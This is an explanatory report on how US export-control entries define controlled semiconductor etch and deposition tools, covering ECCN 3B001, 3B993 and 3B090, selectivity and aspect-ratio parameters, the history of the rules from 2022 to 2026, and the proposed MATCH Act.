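# Writing the Technical Parameters That Define Controlled Etch and Deposition Tools

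## What the tools do and how a control list describes them

Export controls on chipmaking equipment require a company to get a government licence before it ships certain machines to certain countries. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and administers these controls. Its Commerce Control List describes each class of goods by parameters, which are measurable properties, such as wavelength, temperature or switching time, that an exporter can check against a product. A machine that matches an entry needs a licence, but one that falls just short of a single value may not.

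A control list entry can define lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light, by a few properties that track chip generations fairly closely, such as the wavelength of the light source and how accurately the machine aligns one pattern with another. Etch and deposition tools, which remove and add material, have no properties that track chip generations as closely, because one machine can make both old and advanced chips, depending on how its maker equipped it and what the factory programs it to do.

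In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives national security as its reason for the controls. It calls equipment controls central to countering China's plans to expand advanced chip production in support of its military, and says China's leaders have sought for decades to build a chip industry that does not depend on foreign suppliers.

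### Removing and adding material

A chip starts as part of a silicon disc, the wafer, on which a factory (a "fab") builds circuits layer by layer. To make the metal plugs that connect transistors to the wiring above them, the fab first uses a deposition tool to cover the wafer with an insulating film, typically silicon dioxide. It coats this film with a light-sensitive resist, exposes the resist through a mask and washes part of it away, leaving openings where the plugs will go. An etch tool then removes the insulator through the openings, ideally stopping at the layer beneath. Another deposition tool fills the holes with a metal such as tungsten. Polishing removes the excess metal before the fab starts on the next layer.

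Etching may be wet, using liquid chemicals, or dry, using gases. Most dry etching uses a plasma, a gas in which an electric field has broken some of the molecules into ions and reactive fragments called radicals. Because ions carry a charge, the tool can drive them straight down at the wafer, where they etch mainly in that direction. This is called anisotropic etching, and it produces holes and trenches with steep walls. Most radicals carry no charge, so they reach the surface from all directions and etch sideways as readily as downwards. This is called isotropic etching, and most wet etching is isotropic too. The newest logic transistors depend on isotropic etching. To build them, a fab stacks alternating thin sheets of silicon and silicon germanium, then removes the silicon germanium from the side so that the transistor's gate can wrap around the remaining silicon sheets.

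That step works only if the etch spares the silicon. Selectivity measures this as the rate at which the etch removes the target material divided by the rate at which it removes the material meant to stay. At a selectivity of 100:1, clearing 20 nanometres (nm) of silicon germanium also removes about 0.2 nm of exposed silicon. At 10:1 the loss is 2 nm, which is serious for a sheet only a few nanometres thick.

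Aspect ratio is the depth of a hole or trench divided by its width. A hole 100 nm wide and 3 micrometres deep has an aspect ratio of 30:1. As the ratio rises, more ions strike the walls on their way down, less fresh gas gets in and less waste gets out, so the etch slows and the hole may bend or taper. Filling the hole is also difficult, because the film tends to close the mouth before it fills the bottom, leaving a void.

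Fabs have several ways of growing the films, and they differ above all in how well they coat such awkward shapes:

- In chemical vapour deposition (CVD), gases react at the wafer's surface and leave a solid behind. Heat normally drives the reaction. Plasma-enhanced CVD supplies part of the energy electrically and so can run cooler.
- In physical vapour deposition (PVD), the tool transfers the material itself. The commonest form is sputtering, in which ions hit a block of the coating material and knock atoms loose, some of which land on the wafer. The atoms travel in more or less straight lines, so the bottom and walls of a deep hole receive little.
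- In atomic layer deposition (ALD), the tool exposes the wafer to two chemicals in turn, never together. Each reacts only until it has used up the available sites on the surface, then stops. One cycle adds roughly a tenth of a nanometre, which is slow, but the film follows the walls of a narrow hole almost evenly.

CVD and ALD both need a precursor, the chemical that carries the wanted element to the wafer. For metals, the precursor is often an organometallic compound, in which the metal atom is bound to carbon-containing groups that break away during the reaction. Changing the precursor can change the film, the temperature at which it grows and the surfaces it will grow on.

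### Platform, chamber, options and recipe

A fab that orders an etcher receives several things under one name. The platform is the frame with its vacuum system, airlocks and the robot that moves wafers. Process chambers, where the etching or deposition happens, are attached to the platform, and each suits some family of processes. Optional parts include an extra radio-frequency generator, faster gas valves, a heated vessel for a precursor that does not evaporate easily, or a chuck (the plate that holds the wafer) with more separately heated zones. The recipe is the programmed sequence of gases, powers, pressures, temperatures and times for one production step, and the customer's engineers can rewrite it years after delivery.

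These layers matter to a drafter because the difference between an old process and an advanced one may lie in any of them. Fabs making older chips buy many of the same platforms, so a control on the platform alone would reach far beyond advanced production. A control on the recipe alone would be hard to apply at a border, because a machine may ship without any relevant recipe.

The American list treats the layers differently. *The Commerce Control List*, in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of its regulations, has a separate paragraph, 3B001.e, for wafer-handling platforms that can connect more than two functionally different listed process tools in one vacuum system. The chambers fall under the paragraphs on etching and deposition, which include optional parts as conditions. The entry's heading also covers components and accessories "specially designed" for listed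 equipment, so an upgrade kit shipped on its own may also need a licence. The list covers recipes only indirectly, by describing the process for which a maker designed the tool.

### The anatomy of an entry

Every entry has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. In "3B001" the 3 stands for electronics and the B for test, inspection and production equipment; the remaining digits identify the entry. Under the heading BIS gives the reasons for control, the destinations for which each reason triggers a licence requirement, and any exceptions. Only then does the list of items begin. Paragraph 3B993.c.1, on etch tools, shows most of the devices that drafters use. In paraphrase:

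- The equipment is designed or modified for anisotropic etching of dielectric (insulating) materials.
- It enables features with an aspect ratio above 30:1 and a width at the top of less than 100 nm.
- It has all of the following: a radio-frequency power source with at least one pulsed output, and at least one gas valve that switches in less than 300 milliseconds.
- A note adds that the paragraph includes etching by radicals or ions, and by sequential or non-sequential reactions.
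- A technical note defines "radical".

The phrase "having all of the following" means that a tool must meet every condition to fall under this paragraph. A tool whose fastest valve needs 400 milliseconds is therefore outside it, however deep the holes it makes, although a neighbouring paragraph may still cover the tool. Elsewhere BIS writes "having any of the following", and a tool only has to meet one condition. It uses this wording for ALD tools that carry wafers on a rotating support between separate gas zones. Adding a condition therefore narrows what an "all" list covers but widens what an "any" list covers.

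Ordinary notes adjust what a paragraph covers. Some state what it includes, as in the example, and others exclude something, such as tools built for wafers smaller than 300 mm. Technical notes define terms and fix the conditions of measurement, without which a number can be close to meaningless. For example, several etch paragraphs set a threshold for the selectivity of silicon germanium over silicon. The etch rate of silicon germanium depends on how much germanium it contains, so BIS specifies in a technical note that the film must contain at least 30 per cent germanium. Without this requirement, a manufacturer could measure selectivity on a film with less germanium, report a lower figure and stay under the threshold.

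Double quotation marks in a control list entry indicate a term that BIS defines in part 772 of its regulations, the general glossary, while single quotation marks indicate a definition specific to that entry. BIS warns that a word without quotation marks may also have a definition.

Parameters can describe a tool's results, hardware or process, and the current list has a fairly pure example of each kind. Paragraph 3B993.d.3 covers equipment designed for CVD of a carbon layer with a density above 1.6 grams per cubic centimetre. Density is a result parameter, as are selectivity and aspect ratio, because it describes what the tool achieves on the wafer. Paragraph 3B001.c.1.c, on anisotropic dry etchers, uses hardware parameters, namely a pulsed power source, a fast valve and a chuck with twenty or more individually controllable heating or cooling elements. Paragraph 3B001.d.13 covers equipment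 designed to deposit ruthenium from an organometallic compound while the wafer stays between 20 and 500 °C. Precursor and temperature are process parameters, which describe the chemistry or the operating conditions.

Each kind of parameter requires different evidence. An exporter can usually check a hardware parameter from drawings and a parts list, without switching the machine on. A result parameter is closer to what the government cares about, but measuring it requires running a wafer, and the result depends partly on the recipe and the skill of whoever wrote it. Process parameters are closest to the recipe, which is what the customer can most easily change. Drafters often combine the kinds for this reason, as BIS did in 3B993.c.1, where the aspect ratio reflects the government's concern and the valve is something the exporter can look up.

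### What counts as an advanced chip

Behind the parameters stands a category of chip whose production BIS wants to limit. The regulations call it the "advanced-node integrated circuit", "node" being the industry's word for a generation of manufacturing technology. As it stood on 11 August 2026, the definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms* covers any chip that meets one of these criteria:

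| Type of chip | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Logic (processors and the like) | A non-planar transistor architecture, or a production node of 16/14 nm or less |
| NAND (flash storage) | 128 layers or more |
| DRAM (working memory) | A memory cell area below 0.0026 square micrometres, or a memory density above 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die |

A non-planar transistor has a channel that rises from the wafer as a fin or is suspended above it in sheets, rather than lying flat. Because companies use node names partly as marketing labels, the node figure needs an outside reference, and BIS uses a chart in the 2016 edition of an industry roadmap. Through-silicon vias are vertical connections through a chip that let manufacturers stack several chips.

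The DRAM criteria are the most elaborate. BIS originally used a half-pitch (half the spacing between repeating lines in the memory array) of 18 nm or less, and it revised the criteria in the rule of December 2024. The cell-area limit corresponds to a square about 51 nm on a side. Density is capacity divided by area, and a note specifies which area to use: the die area for a single die, the footprint for a bare stack, and the package area for a stack inside a package. A 16-gigabit die measuring 90 square millimetres has a density of about 0.18 gigabits per square millimetre, which is below the limit. Eight such dies in a bare stack hold 128 gigabits over the same footprint, or about 1.4 gigabits per square millimetre, seven times the limit, so stacking alone can make older memory dies count as an advanced-node chip.

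BIS wrote the definition for parts 734 and 744 of its regulations, which deal with jurisdiction over foreign-made goods and with prohibited end uses and users. The definition does not by itself classify an etcher. A tool that matches 3B001.c is classified there even if the buyer intends to make only older chips. If a tool matches no paragraph of 3B001, it stays outside that entry whatever the buyer plans to make, but an end-use rule, which makes the licence requirement depend on what the buyer will do, may still apply.

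### From 3B090 to the text in force

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began the current series of controls on 7 October 2022 with a new entry, ECCN 3B090, for deposition equipment that it considered essential to advanced-node production. *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), published on 25 October and in effect from 17 November, removed 3B090 and moved most of its contents into the older entry 3B001, because BIS reasoned that using existing numbers would make compliance and enforcement easier around the world. The rule also added other types of equipment, including etch tools, in a paragraph that had once held an earlier etch control.

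When BIS moved and renumbered the paragraphs, it also changed some of the controls. It added the words "electroless-plating" to a paragraph on cobalt electroplating after a commenter pointed out that this alternative method served the same advanced process. It removed a paragraph on PVD of thin cobalt layers because it accepted that the paragraph was not specific to equipment for advanced chips.

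In September 2024 BIS imposed a worldwide licence requirement on a handful of chipmaking tools and created an exception called "implemented export controls" (IEC), as described in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies*. Two etch paragraphs now carry that requirement: 3B001.c.1.a, on highly selective isotropic dry etching, and 3B001.c.1.c, the paragraph with the twenty-element chuck. For the other etch paragraphs in 3B001 and the deposition paragraphs in 3B001.d, the national security and regional stability requirements apply to Macau and Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

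The December 2024 rule added two more entries, 3B993 and 3B994. It took effect on 2 December, with compliance on these entries due by 31 December. Blank Rome (2024), a law firm, describes 3B993 as covering certain tools released from the stricter controls of 3B001, and 3B994 as covering equipment that can support advanced-node production but does not warrant such strict controls. Only 3B993 is relevant to etching and deposition, since 3B994 covers only ion implanters and measuring equipment. A less strict residual entry, 3B991, includes many ordinary plasma etchers and CVD tools. BIS controls it only for anti-terrorism reasons, and confirmed in its 2023 rule that such equipment generally needs no licence for China unless a listed end use is involved.

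Later rules have mostly concerned chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) appeared in January 2025. A year later, the Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials review certain chip exports but did not change the control list. In April 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved a date in a note to a chip entry. The largest recent change, the Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. Its summary covers overseas data centres, chip exports to five additional countries and the presumptions that chip fabricators face, and announces no amendment to the tool entries or to the definition of an advanced-node chip. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim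 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the same main changes and none to tools.

BIS therefore appears to have left the etch and deposition entries substantially as they stood after December 2024, and they were in force in that form on 12 August 2026. Individual words and numbers may still have changed. The rules of January 2025 and November 2026 both amended part 774, which contains the control list, and a summary may omit a correction to a single threshold even when it changes a tool's classification.

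## Deciding which tools to catch

Before writing any parameters, a drafter has to decide which machines the entry should cover. In etching and deposition, there is no clear boundary around the machines that make advanced chips, which are the obvious ones to cover.

### Why old and new fabs share hardware

Equipment makers reuse their designs because a vacuum platform takes years to develop and prove reliable. They keep the frame, the wafer robot and much of the chamber from one generation to the next, and change the parts that a new process requires. Fabs welcome this, since their technicians already know the machine and have spare parts in stock. A fab making car chips may therefore buy hardware first developed for a leading-edge customer, while an advanced fab keeps using an older design wherever it is good enough.

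A less capable tool is good enough for many steps, because much of an advanced chip is coarse. In its October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security described the contacts and the lowest wiring layers as the smallest and most critical wiring. The wires widen from tens of nanometres at the bottom to a micrometre or more at the top, where they distribute power across the chip. Etching those top layers is not much harder on a leading processor than it was on a chip twenty years ago. Suppliers can therefore divide the work. According to Fuller (2023), a scholar of Chinese technology policy at Copenhagen Business School, the Chinese etch-tool maker AMEC was selling equipment for non-critical steps at 5 nm, although even at 28 nm its tools covered only non-critical and semi-critical steps.

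Techniques also move between types of chip. Makers of power transistors and motion sensors etched deep trenches in silicon long before memory makers needed deep holes for through-silicon vias. Image sensors also used these vias before memory did. DRAM makers used ALD to coat capacitors before logic companies adopted it for the insulator under the transistor's gate. A demanding property, such as a very deep and narrow hole, may therefore indicate a particular type of chip rather than a recent generation.

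Fuller's purchasing figures show the same companies selling to both kinds of fab. Lam Research, an American firm, supplied 46 per cent of the etch equipment bought in 2021 by YMTC, China's leading maker of NAND. In the first ten months of 2022 it supplied 48.9 per cent of the etch equipment bought by Hua Hong, a contract chipmaker that mostly makes mature-node chips. These figures are shares by company, so the two customers may have bought different models.

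Lithography machines are easier to rank. The smallest half-pitch that a scanner, the machine that projects the pattern, can print in one exposure is roughly

half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

where the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can handle, and k is a process factor that cannot fall below 0.25. An immersion scanner, which has water between the lens and the wafer, uses light of 193 nm and has an aperture of up to 1.35, so its limit is about 36 nm. No recipe can change that.

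Fabs can get round the limit by multipatterning, which means building a dense pattern from several exposures, or depositing a film on the sides of printed lines and using it as a finer stencil. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in December 2024 that multipatterning lets older scanners make advanced chips. Multipatterning also shifts some of the work of making small features from the scanner to the etch and deposition tools, which is one reason to control them. The Bureau also limits overlay, the error in aligning one pattern with another, which matters more when a fab prints a layer in several rounds. Those limits are debatable too. Fuller points out that a Dutch limit of 1.5 nm still left one ASML scanner, the 1980Di, available for logic chips down to 10 nm. But a drafter can at least rank scanners on both scales. Etchers can't be ranked this way, because a mature memory fab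 may need deeper holes than an advanced logic fab, while the logic fab may need better selectivity.

### Catching too much and catching too little

An entry can be too broad, catching tools that mature fabs use, or too narrow, missing tools that advanced fabs need. If it is too broad, exporters have to apply for licences for ordinary sales, officials have to read the applications, and customers have a reason to look for another supplier, but a licensing officer can still approve individual sales. If it is too narrow, exporters don't have to apply for a licence unless an end-use rule covers the sale, and amending the entry later won't bring back machines that fabs have already installed.

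The October 2022 entry 3B090 drew complaints that it was too broad, and the Bureau of Industry and Security answered them a year later. In three of these complaints, industry commenters said that deposition paragraphs also covered tools long used to make mature-node chips.

Paragraph 3B090.a.2 covered CVD equipment capable of filling features with cobalt or tungsten from the bottom up, leaving no void or seam larger than 3 nm. A commenter thought "or tungsten" was a mistake, because fabs had used tungsten CVD at 90 nm and above for more than two decades. The commenter proposed deleting the words or the whole paragraph, since 3B090.a.8 already described the equipment for cobalt. BIS kept the control, renumbered it 3B001.d.2, and specified the tungsten capabilities more precisely. It also replaced "capable of" because it feared the phrase might cover equipment for older logic chips. The complaint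 had some merit, but it was about tungsten CVD in general, and a tool can deposit tungsten without being able to fill a feature from the bottom up to that standard.

Paragraph 3B090.a.6 covered PVD equipment that could deposit a cobalt layer of 10 nm or less on top of copper or cobalt interconnects, the chip's metal wiring. A commenter said that mature fabs, such as those working at 65 nm, had used such equipment for more than a decade. BIS agreed to drop the paragraph.

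The outcome for 3B090.a.11 is less clear. This paragraph covered ALD equipment capable of filling features with tungsten or cobalt without voids. A commenter said that its wording also caught tools used in mature production for more than ten years, and asked BIS to limit it to filling by ALD. BIS replied that it had not adopted the recommendation and had moved the control to 3B001.d.11. Later in the same document, however, BIS gives the new location as 3B001.d.7 and explains that the new wording covers equipment designed to fill an entire interconnect, not tools designed only to deposit a layer of tungsten by ALD. That is at least part of what the commenter wanted. BIS also narrowed the paragraph by removing cobalt. It removed a condition that the aspect ratio exceed 5:1 as well, which on its own would have widened the paragraph.

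The commenters stood to benefit from fewer controls, and BIS's summary of their comments gives node sizes and dates but no sales figures. Even so, BIS fully conceded one of their three points and adjusted its wording on the other two.

There is less evidence of the opposite error, perhaps because exporters have little reason to point out a control that misses their products. One exception was the comment about electroless plating that led BIS to widen a cobalt paragraph in 2023. BIS itself found another case in the new 3B001.d.11, which covered equipment for depositing tungsten nitride, among other things. BIS had called this equipment necessary for defect-free tungsten. In December 2024 it deleted the paragraph because the parameters did not control the intended equipment, whereas three neighbouring paragraphs did.

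Fuller reports a more serious allegation from an interview, that industry insiders wrote some of the 2022 standards in such a way that no existing tool would meet them. The interviewee's example was etching equipment, which is puzzling because 3B090 listed only deposition equipment.

His account of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, is more useful to a drafter. He writes that SMIC ordered tools ostensibly for its older fabs, although they could plausibly serve only its advanced fab in Shanghai. The tools were so specialised that officials could in principle have recognised that the stated purpose was false. If SMIC had ordered a tool that both kinds of fab use, nobody could have told from the tool alone whether its claim was true.

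### The move to 3B993

In October 2023 BIS was fairly confident that its enlarged list avoided mature production. It had determined that the newly added items were, "with limited exceptions", used only for logic chips with non-planar transistors or at 16/14 nm or below. A little over a year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security moved seven of them to the new entry 3B993, citing their "node-agnostic nature" and their established use outside advanced production. Three of the seven are for etching or deposition:

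| Former paragraph | Equipment | New paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 3B001.c.1.b | High-aspect-ratio etching | 3B993.c.1 |
| 3B001.d.14 | Dielectric deposition assisted by radicals that the tool generates away from the wafer | 3B993.d.1 |
| 3B001.d.16 | Dielectric deposition on several vertically stacked wafers at once | 3B993.d.2 |

The other four are less advanced lithography equipment, two kinds of cleaning equipment, and annealing equipment, which heats wafers to change the properties of their materials.

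BIS did not explain how the move fits with its earlier finding. It had added all seven items to 3B001 in October 2023, so either they were the limited exceptions or BIS had since changed its mind about who uses them. The finding looks doubtful for high-aspect-ratio etching in any case, because BIS mentioned only logic chips in it, yet BIS itself associates etching such deep holes in insulating material with DRAM capacitors.

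BIS gave nearly the same technical reason for controlling these etchers in 2023, when it placed them in 3B001, and in 2024, when it moved them to 3B993. In both rules it wrote that their features produce the vertical edges required in leading-edge devices. The two decisions are compatible only if equipment can be necessary for advanced chips without being specific to them, and BIS's new test for sorting equipment relies on this distinction. In BIS's view, equipment in 3B001 is "used exclusively or designed specifically" for advanced production. Equipment in 3B993 enables advanced production but also has legitimate uses elsewhere, so BIS does not think it warrants a licence requirement for whole countries.

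To establish exclusive use, a drafter has to find out which fabs run the tool and for what, and the answer may change as soon as a mature fab buys one. Specific design depends on the maker's purpose, which later sales do not alter. Because BIS joined the two criteria with "or", a tool designed for advanced chips can stay in 3B001 even after mature fabs adopt it. The test is only for drafters. BIS stated it in the explanation that accompanied the rule, and exporters still go by the parameters.

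BIS divided some techniques by degree rather than making an all-or-nothing choice. It reused the number 3B001.d.14 for a narrower version of the control it had moved, covering films with better insulating properties in smaller and more closely spaced features. It similarly divided the controls on etchers with finely controlled chucks and on equipment that deposits DRAM capacitor insulators, putting the more demanding version in 3B001 and the less demanding one in 3B993. This lets the drafter control part of a shared technique, but it requires more paragraphs and leaves more thresholds to defend. BIS conceded in the same rule that calibrated controls tend to be more complex than broad ones.

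### Trying the test on two process steps

*Metal on metal area-selective deposition* (Merkx and Mackus, 2022) compares two processes that grow metal on metal but not on the surrounding insulator. One of them, which puts a thin cobalt cap on copper wiring, is in volume production. Electric current gradually displaces copper atoms, and the problem worsens as wires shrink because more of the copper lies near a surface. The cobalt holds the surface atoms in place. A 1.6 nm cap is enough to make the wire more reliable. Above about 3 nm, the process loses selectivity, cobalt grows between the wires, and current leakage and the share of faulty chips rise.

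If the commenter in 2023 was right about 65 nm, cobalt capping enables advanced production but is not unique to it. The need for capping grows as wires shrink and does not begin at a particular node. A 10 nm thickness limit could not separate advanced from mature use either, because on these figures a useful cap is much thinner than 10 nm at any node. (The comparison is approximate, because the figures are for CVD and 3B090.a.6 covered PVD.) BIS dropped the control altogether in 2023, when 3B993 did not exist, but today it could consider putting such a paragraph there. The 2023 revision kept a separate paragraph on a selective cobalt process, with a note excluding non-selective equipment, so BIS apparently thought selectivity was a better dividing line than thickness.

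Researchers have studied selective tungsten deposition since the 1980s as a way of filling holes from the exposed metal at the bottom. Tungsten hexafluoride gas sticks to metal but not to silicon dioxide, and hydrogen splits into reactive atoms only on metal, so in theory tungsten should grow only there. In practice, by-products of the reaction settled on the oxide and seeded unwanted tungsten. Fabs then needed 100 nm to a micrometre of metal, and the process could not stay selective long enough to grow it. For decades the industry failed to make it work in production. As chips shrank, the holes came to need only tens of nanometres of metal, and by 2022 Applied Materials, an American equipment maker, was selling a dedicated tool for it, as Merkx and Mackus note.

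Selective tungsten growth is an old technique, but the sorting test does not class it as mature, because the test counts use in production and mature fabs had tried the process without adopting it. If the new tool sells mainly because advanced chips have such small contacts, it belongs in 3B001. BIS has put equipment for selective tungsten growth without a barrier layer there, in paragraph d.12, because the resulting contacts have much lower resistance. The commenter who described decades of use at 90 nm probably had in mind ordinary tungsten CVD, which coats the whole surface. The drafter therefore needs to know which variant of a process a fab runs, since "tungsten CVD" can mean either one.

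### Which way to err

When the evidence is unclear, the industry commenters would rather the list miss some tools than catch mature ones. Many also warned that unilateral controls encourage foreign companies to design American products out of their supply chains. BIS has shown sympathy for this view. In 2023 it compared its approach to a scalpel and said it wanted to interfere with trade no more than necessary.

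Fuller thinks narrowing the standards in 2023 was a mistake. He argues that the change would have made sense if the broad standards had been stopping sales to mature fabs. By his account, BIS was instead approving licences freely, even for some advanced equipment, so narrower standards would leave officials with fewer grounds to refuse. His evidence on licensing is a source close to the American equipment makers and a surge in their sales to China in the third quarter of 2023. If he is right, a broad entry harms ordinary trade less than its critics feared, but it also protects less than its wording suggests.

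Some members of Congress would go much further. In its original form, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (MATCH Act, 2026) would have covered all cryogenic etch equipment, which cools the wafer far below freezing to etch deep holes. It would also have covered all cobalt deposition equipment and all tools for depositing or etching through-silicon vias, "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics", and everything in 3B993 unless officials decided otherwise. The Office of Rep. Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* describes the ban as extending to cryogenic etch tools "for advanced and legacy chips". The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, supported the bill as a way to close critical gaps and maintain the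 American lead in computing power for AI.

A drafter who names whole techniques in this way hardly needs parameters, and an exporter cannot avoid the control by staying below a threshold. But the wording would have brought the thin-cobalt tools that BIS had released in 2023 back under control. It would also have caught equipment for older kinds of through-silicon via, which BIS had tried to exclude when it wrote its own parameters in December 2024.

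The bill's general definition also replaces BIS's sorting test. Officials would instead ask whether China or another country of concern already makes comparable equipment in high volume. If none does, the tool qualifies for control no matter how many mature fabs use it, because the purpose is to withhold equipment those countries cannot make themselves.

Equipment suppliers opposed the broad version, according to *USMCA Enters Annual Review* by the market research firm TrendForce. Baumgartner then offered a narrower text, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which omits the named etch and deposition categories. Apart from equipment that already faces a presumption of denial, its minimum list consists of 3B001, the test and inspection equipment in 3B002, and part of the lithography paragraph of 3B993. The etch and deposition tools in 3B993 are no longer included automatically,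 but officials could still add them by finding that no country of concern makes a comparable product in volume.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April 2026, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). It was not yet law in late November, when the Dutch trade minister, quoted in Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), was trying to have it removed from the annual American defence bill. The minister told parliament that the link with the defence bill had made the MATCH Act much more likely to be adopted.

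## Writing parameters for etch tools

After choosing which etch tools to control, a drafter needs a measurable property that distinguishes them from other tools. BIS uses a single ratio for tools that free the channels of the newest transistors. For tools that etch deep holes in insulators, it specifies the shape of the hole and sometimes adds conditions on the hardware. It has two paragraphs on etching for chip packaging, one listing features of the machine and the other specifying how fast and how evenly it etches.

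### Removing silicon germanium and sparing silicon

Flat transistors relied mostly on anisotropic etching. Joy, Voronin and colleagues at the equipment maker Tokyo Electron note that three-dimensional transistors need more isotropic etching, with high selectivity between materials. The clearest example is the gate-all-around transistor, whose gate surrounds a stack of thin silicon sheets.

Semiconductor Engineering's *What's Different About Next-Gen Transistors* shows where isotropic etching comes into the process. The fab cuts its stack of silicon and silicon germanium layers into narrow pillars, then etches a few nanometres sideways into the exposed ends of the silicon germanium. It fills these cavities with an insulator, called the inner spacer, to separate the gate from the source and drain, the terminals that current flows between. Later, the channel release step removes the remaining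 silicon germanium, leaving the silicon sheets suspended. *Gate-All-Around Selective Etches*, by Oniki and Holsteyns (2019) of the Belgian research centre imec, includes both etches among those that need high selectivity.

In its October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security gave the same reason for adding paragraph 3B001.c.1.a. The paragraph covers equipment designed or modified for isotropic dry etching with a "largest" silicon germanium-to-silicon selectivity of 100:1 or more. The damage to the silicon follows directly from this ratio:

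silicon lost from a surface = silicon germanium removed ÷ selectivity

Suppose the etch has to work 30 nm inwards from the edge of a silicon sheet. The silicon at the edge is exposed to the etch gas throughout, so each face loses 0.3 nm there at a selectivity of 100:1 and 1.5 nm at 20:1. The gas attacks the sheet from above and below, so the total loss of thickness is 0.6 nm or 3 nm. At 20:1, a sheet that started out 6 nm thick would taper, losing half its thickness at the edge and almost nothing further in, where the etch uncovers the silicon last. Fabs also run the etch for longer than this to make sure they clear the whole wafer. An etch that lasts 50% longer removes 0.9 nm at 100:1 and 4.5 nm at 20:1. At 20:1, that leaves a quarter of the sheet's thickness at the edge.

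The parameter is therefore close to what the fab needs, but an etch does not suddenly become usable at 100:1. At 80:1 the basic etch would remove 0.75 nm from the sheet instead of 0.6 nm, and some fabs might accept that.

Selectivity matters less for the inner spacer because the etch is short. Etching a cavity 7 nm deep removes only 0.35 nm of silicon from each surface, even at a selectivity of 20:1. The depth and shape of the cavity matter more. If it is too deep, the spacer takes up room that the gate needs. According to Semiconductor Engineering, wet etching tends to leave a half-moon profile because the liquid forms a meniscus between neighbouring sheets, and researchers at Hitachi saw a rounded front with dry etching too. With a rounded profile, the later release etch can expose the source and drain, so that the gate metal touches them. Paragraph c.1.a sets no condition on shape or depth,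 so a tool could make poor spacers despite meeting it, or adequate ones without meeting it.

Semiconductor Digest describes a paper from the 2019 International Electron Devices Meeting in which a dry etch for the spacer cavities reached 150:1, well above the threshold.

The ratio also measures selectivity in only one direction. Some developers make the channels from silicon germanium and remove the silicon between them. A tool built only for that process would etch silicon much faster than silicon germanium, so its silicon germanium-to-silicon selectivity would be low and it would fall outside the paragraph. Such a specialised tool may not be worth selling, however. *Isotropic silicon and silicon-germanium etching with tunable selectivity* (Kal, Mosden and Tapily, 2018), a patent assigned to Tokyo Electron, describes a method for etching both materials, which suggests that one machine might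 do either job.

### The same ratio for wet tools

Paragraph 3B001.c.2 applies the 100:1 threshold to equipment designed for wet chemical processing. If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had controlled only dry etchers, a fab could have looked for a wet process to do the same job. BIS acknowledged that fabs use wet processing for many purposes, including cleaning and electroplating, but said it was controlling this equipment because of its high selectivity.

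In a wet process, however, the selectivity comes largely from the liquid. *SiGe Selective Etching to Enable Bottom and Middle Dielectric Isolations* describes a family of formulated chemicals that etched silicon germanium with 30 per cent germanium 338 times as fast as silicon germanium with 15 per cent. This ratio compares two silicon germanium alloys, but the etch rate rose steeply with germanium content, so the selectivity over pure silicon is probably at least as high. The experimenters found that the flow of liquid in their beaker did not affect the etch rate. They took this as a sign that the chemical reaction limited the rate, and expected the process to etch evenly across a spinning 300 mm wafer.

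A fab can buy such a liquid separately and use it in a general-purpose wet processor, which makes c.2 hard to apply. If "largest" means the best result with any liquid the machine can safely hold, the paragraph may cover many ordinary cleaning tools. If the exporter assesses the machine as it ships, without chemicals, it has no selectivity. The most workable reading is probably that the tool's maker must have designed it for a process that reaches 100:1, but the paragraph does not include that requirement. It joins "designed for wet chemical processing" to the ratio with "and having", as if the ratio were a property of the machine. A drafter could avoid the problem by writing "designed for the selective wet etching of silicon germanium".

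### Conditions for measuring selectivity

An exporter can calculate selectivity only after measuring two etch rates, and both depend on the sample and the recipe. In *Isotropic Etching of Si1-xGex Buried Layers Selectively to Si*, Vizioz, Billon and colleagues (2006) adjusted a dry process to avoid etching the surrounding silicon, and studied the effects of germanium content, layer thickness and mask type. In *Dry etching of SiGe alloys by xenon difluoride*, Xuan, Adam and colleagues (2008) measured how xenon difluoride etching varied with composition and gas pressure.

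The fab chooses the germanium content, and may use more than one value in the same transistor. Xie's 2019 patent, *Nanosheet transistor with uniform effective gate length*, varies it from layer to layer so that the etch leaves cavities of equal size. Other designs put an insulating layer under the whole transistor. To make room for it, the fab grows a bottom layer with more germanium than the rest and removes that layer first. According to Semiconductor Digest, the developers of one such process had to lower the germanium content of the upper layers so that the first etch would leave them intact. They then had to change the channel-release etch to keep its selectivity over silicon. *Selective Sige Vapor Etching Using Br2 in View of Nanosheet Devices* explains that when channels are less than 10 nm across, the first etch must consume very little of either the silicon or the remaining silicon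 germanium.

The technical note deals with this variation by requiring a germanium content of at least 30 per cent. The 150:1 result from 2019 would not count, because the film contained 25 per cent germanium. If selectivity rises with germanium content in that process too, the process would pass at 30 per cent.

The wording "greater than or equal to 30%" creates a smaller problem. A tool might reach 90:1 on a film with 30 per cent germanium and 140:1 on one with 40 per cent. Both films satisfy the note, and the word "largest" suggests that the exporter should use the higher figure. But the note also gives the formula Si0.70Ge0.30, which describes a film with exactly 30 per cent germanium and suggests using the lower figure. The note would have been clearer if it had specified a single composition.

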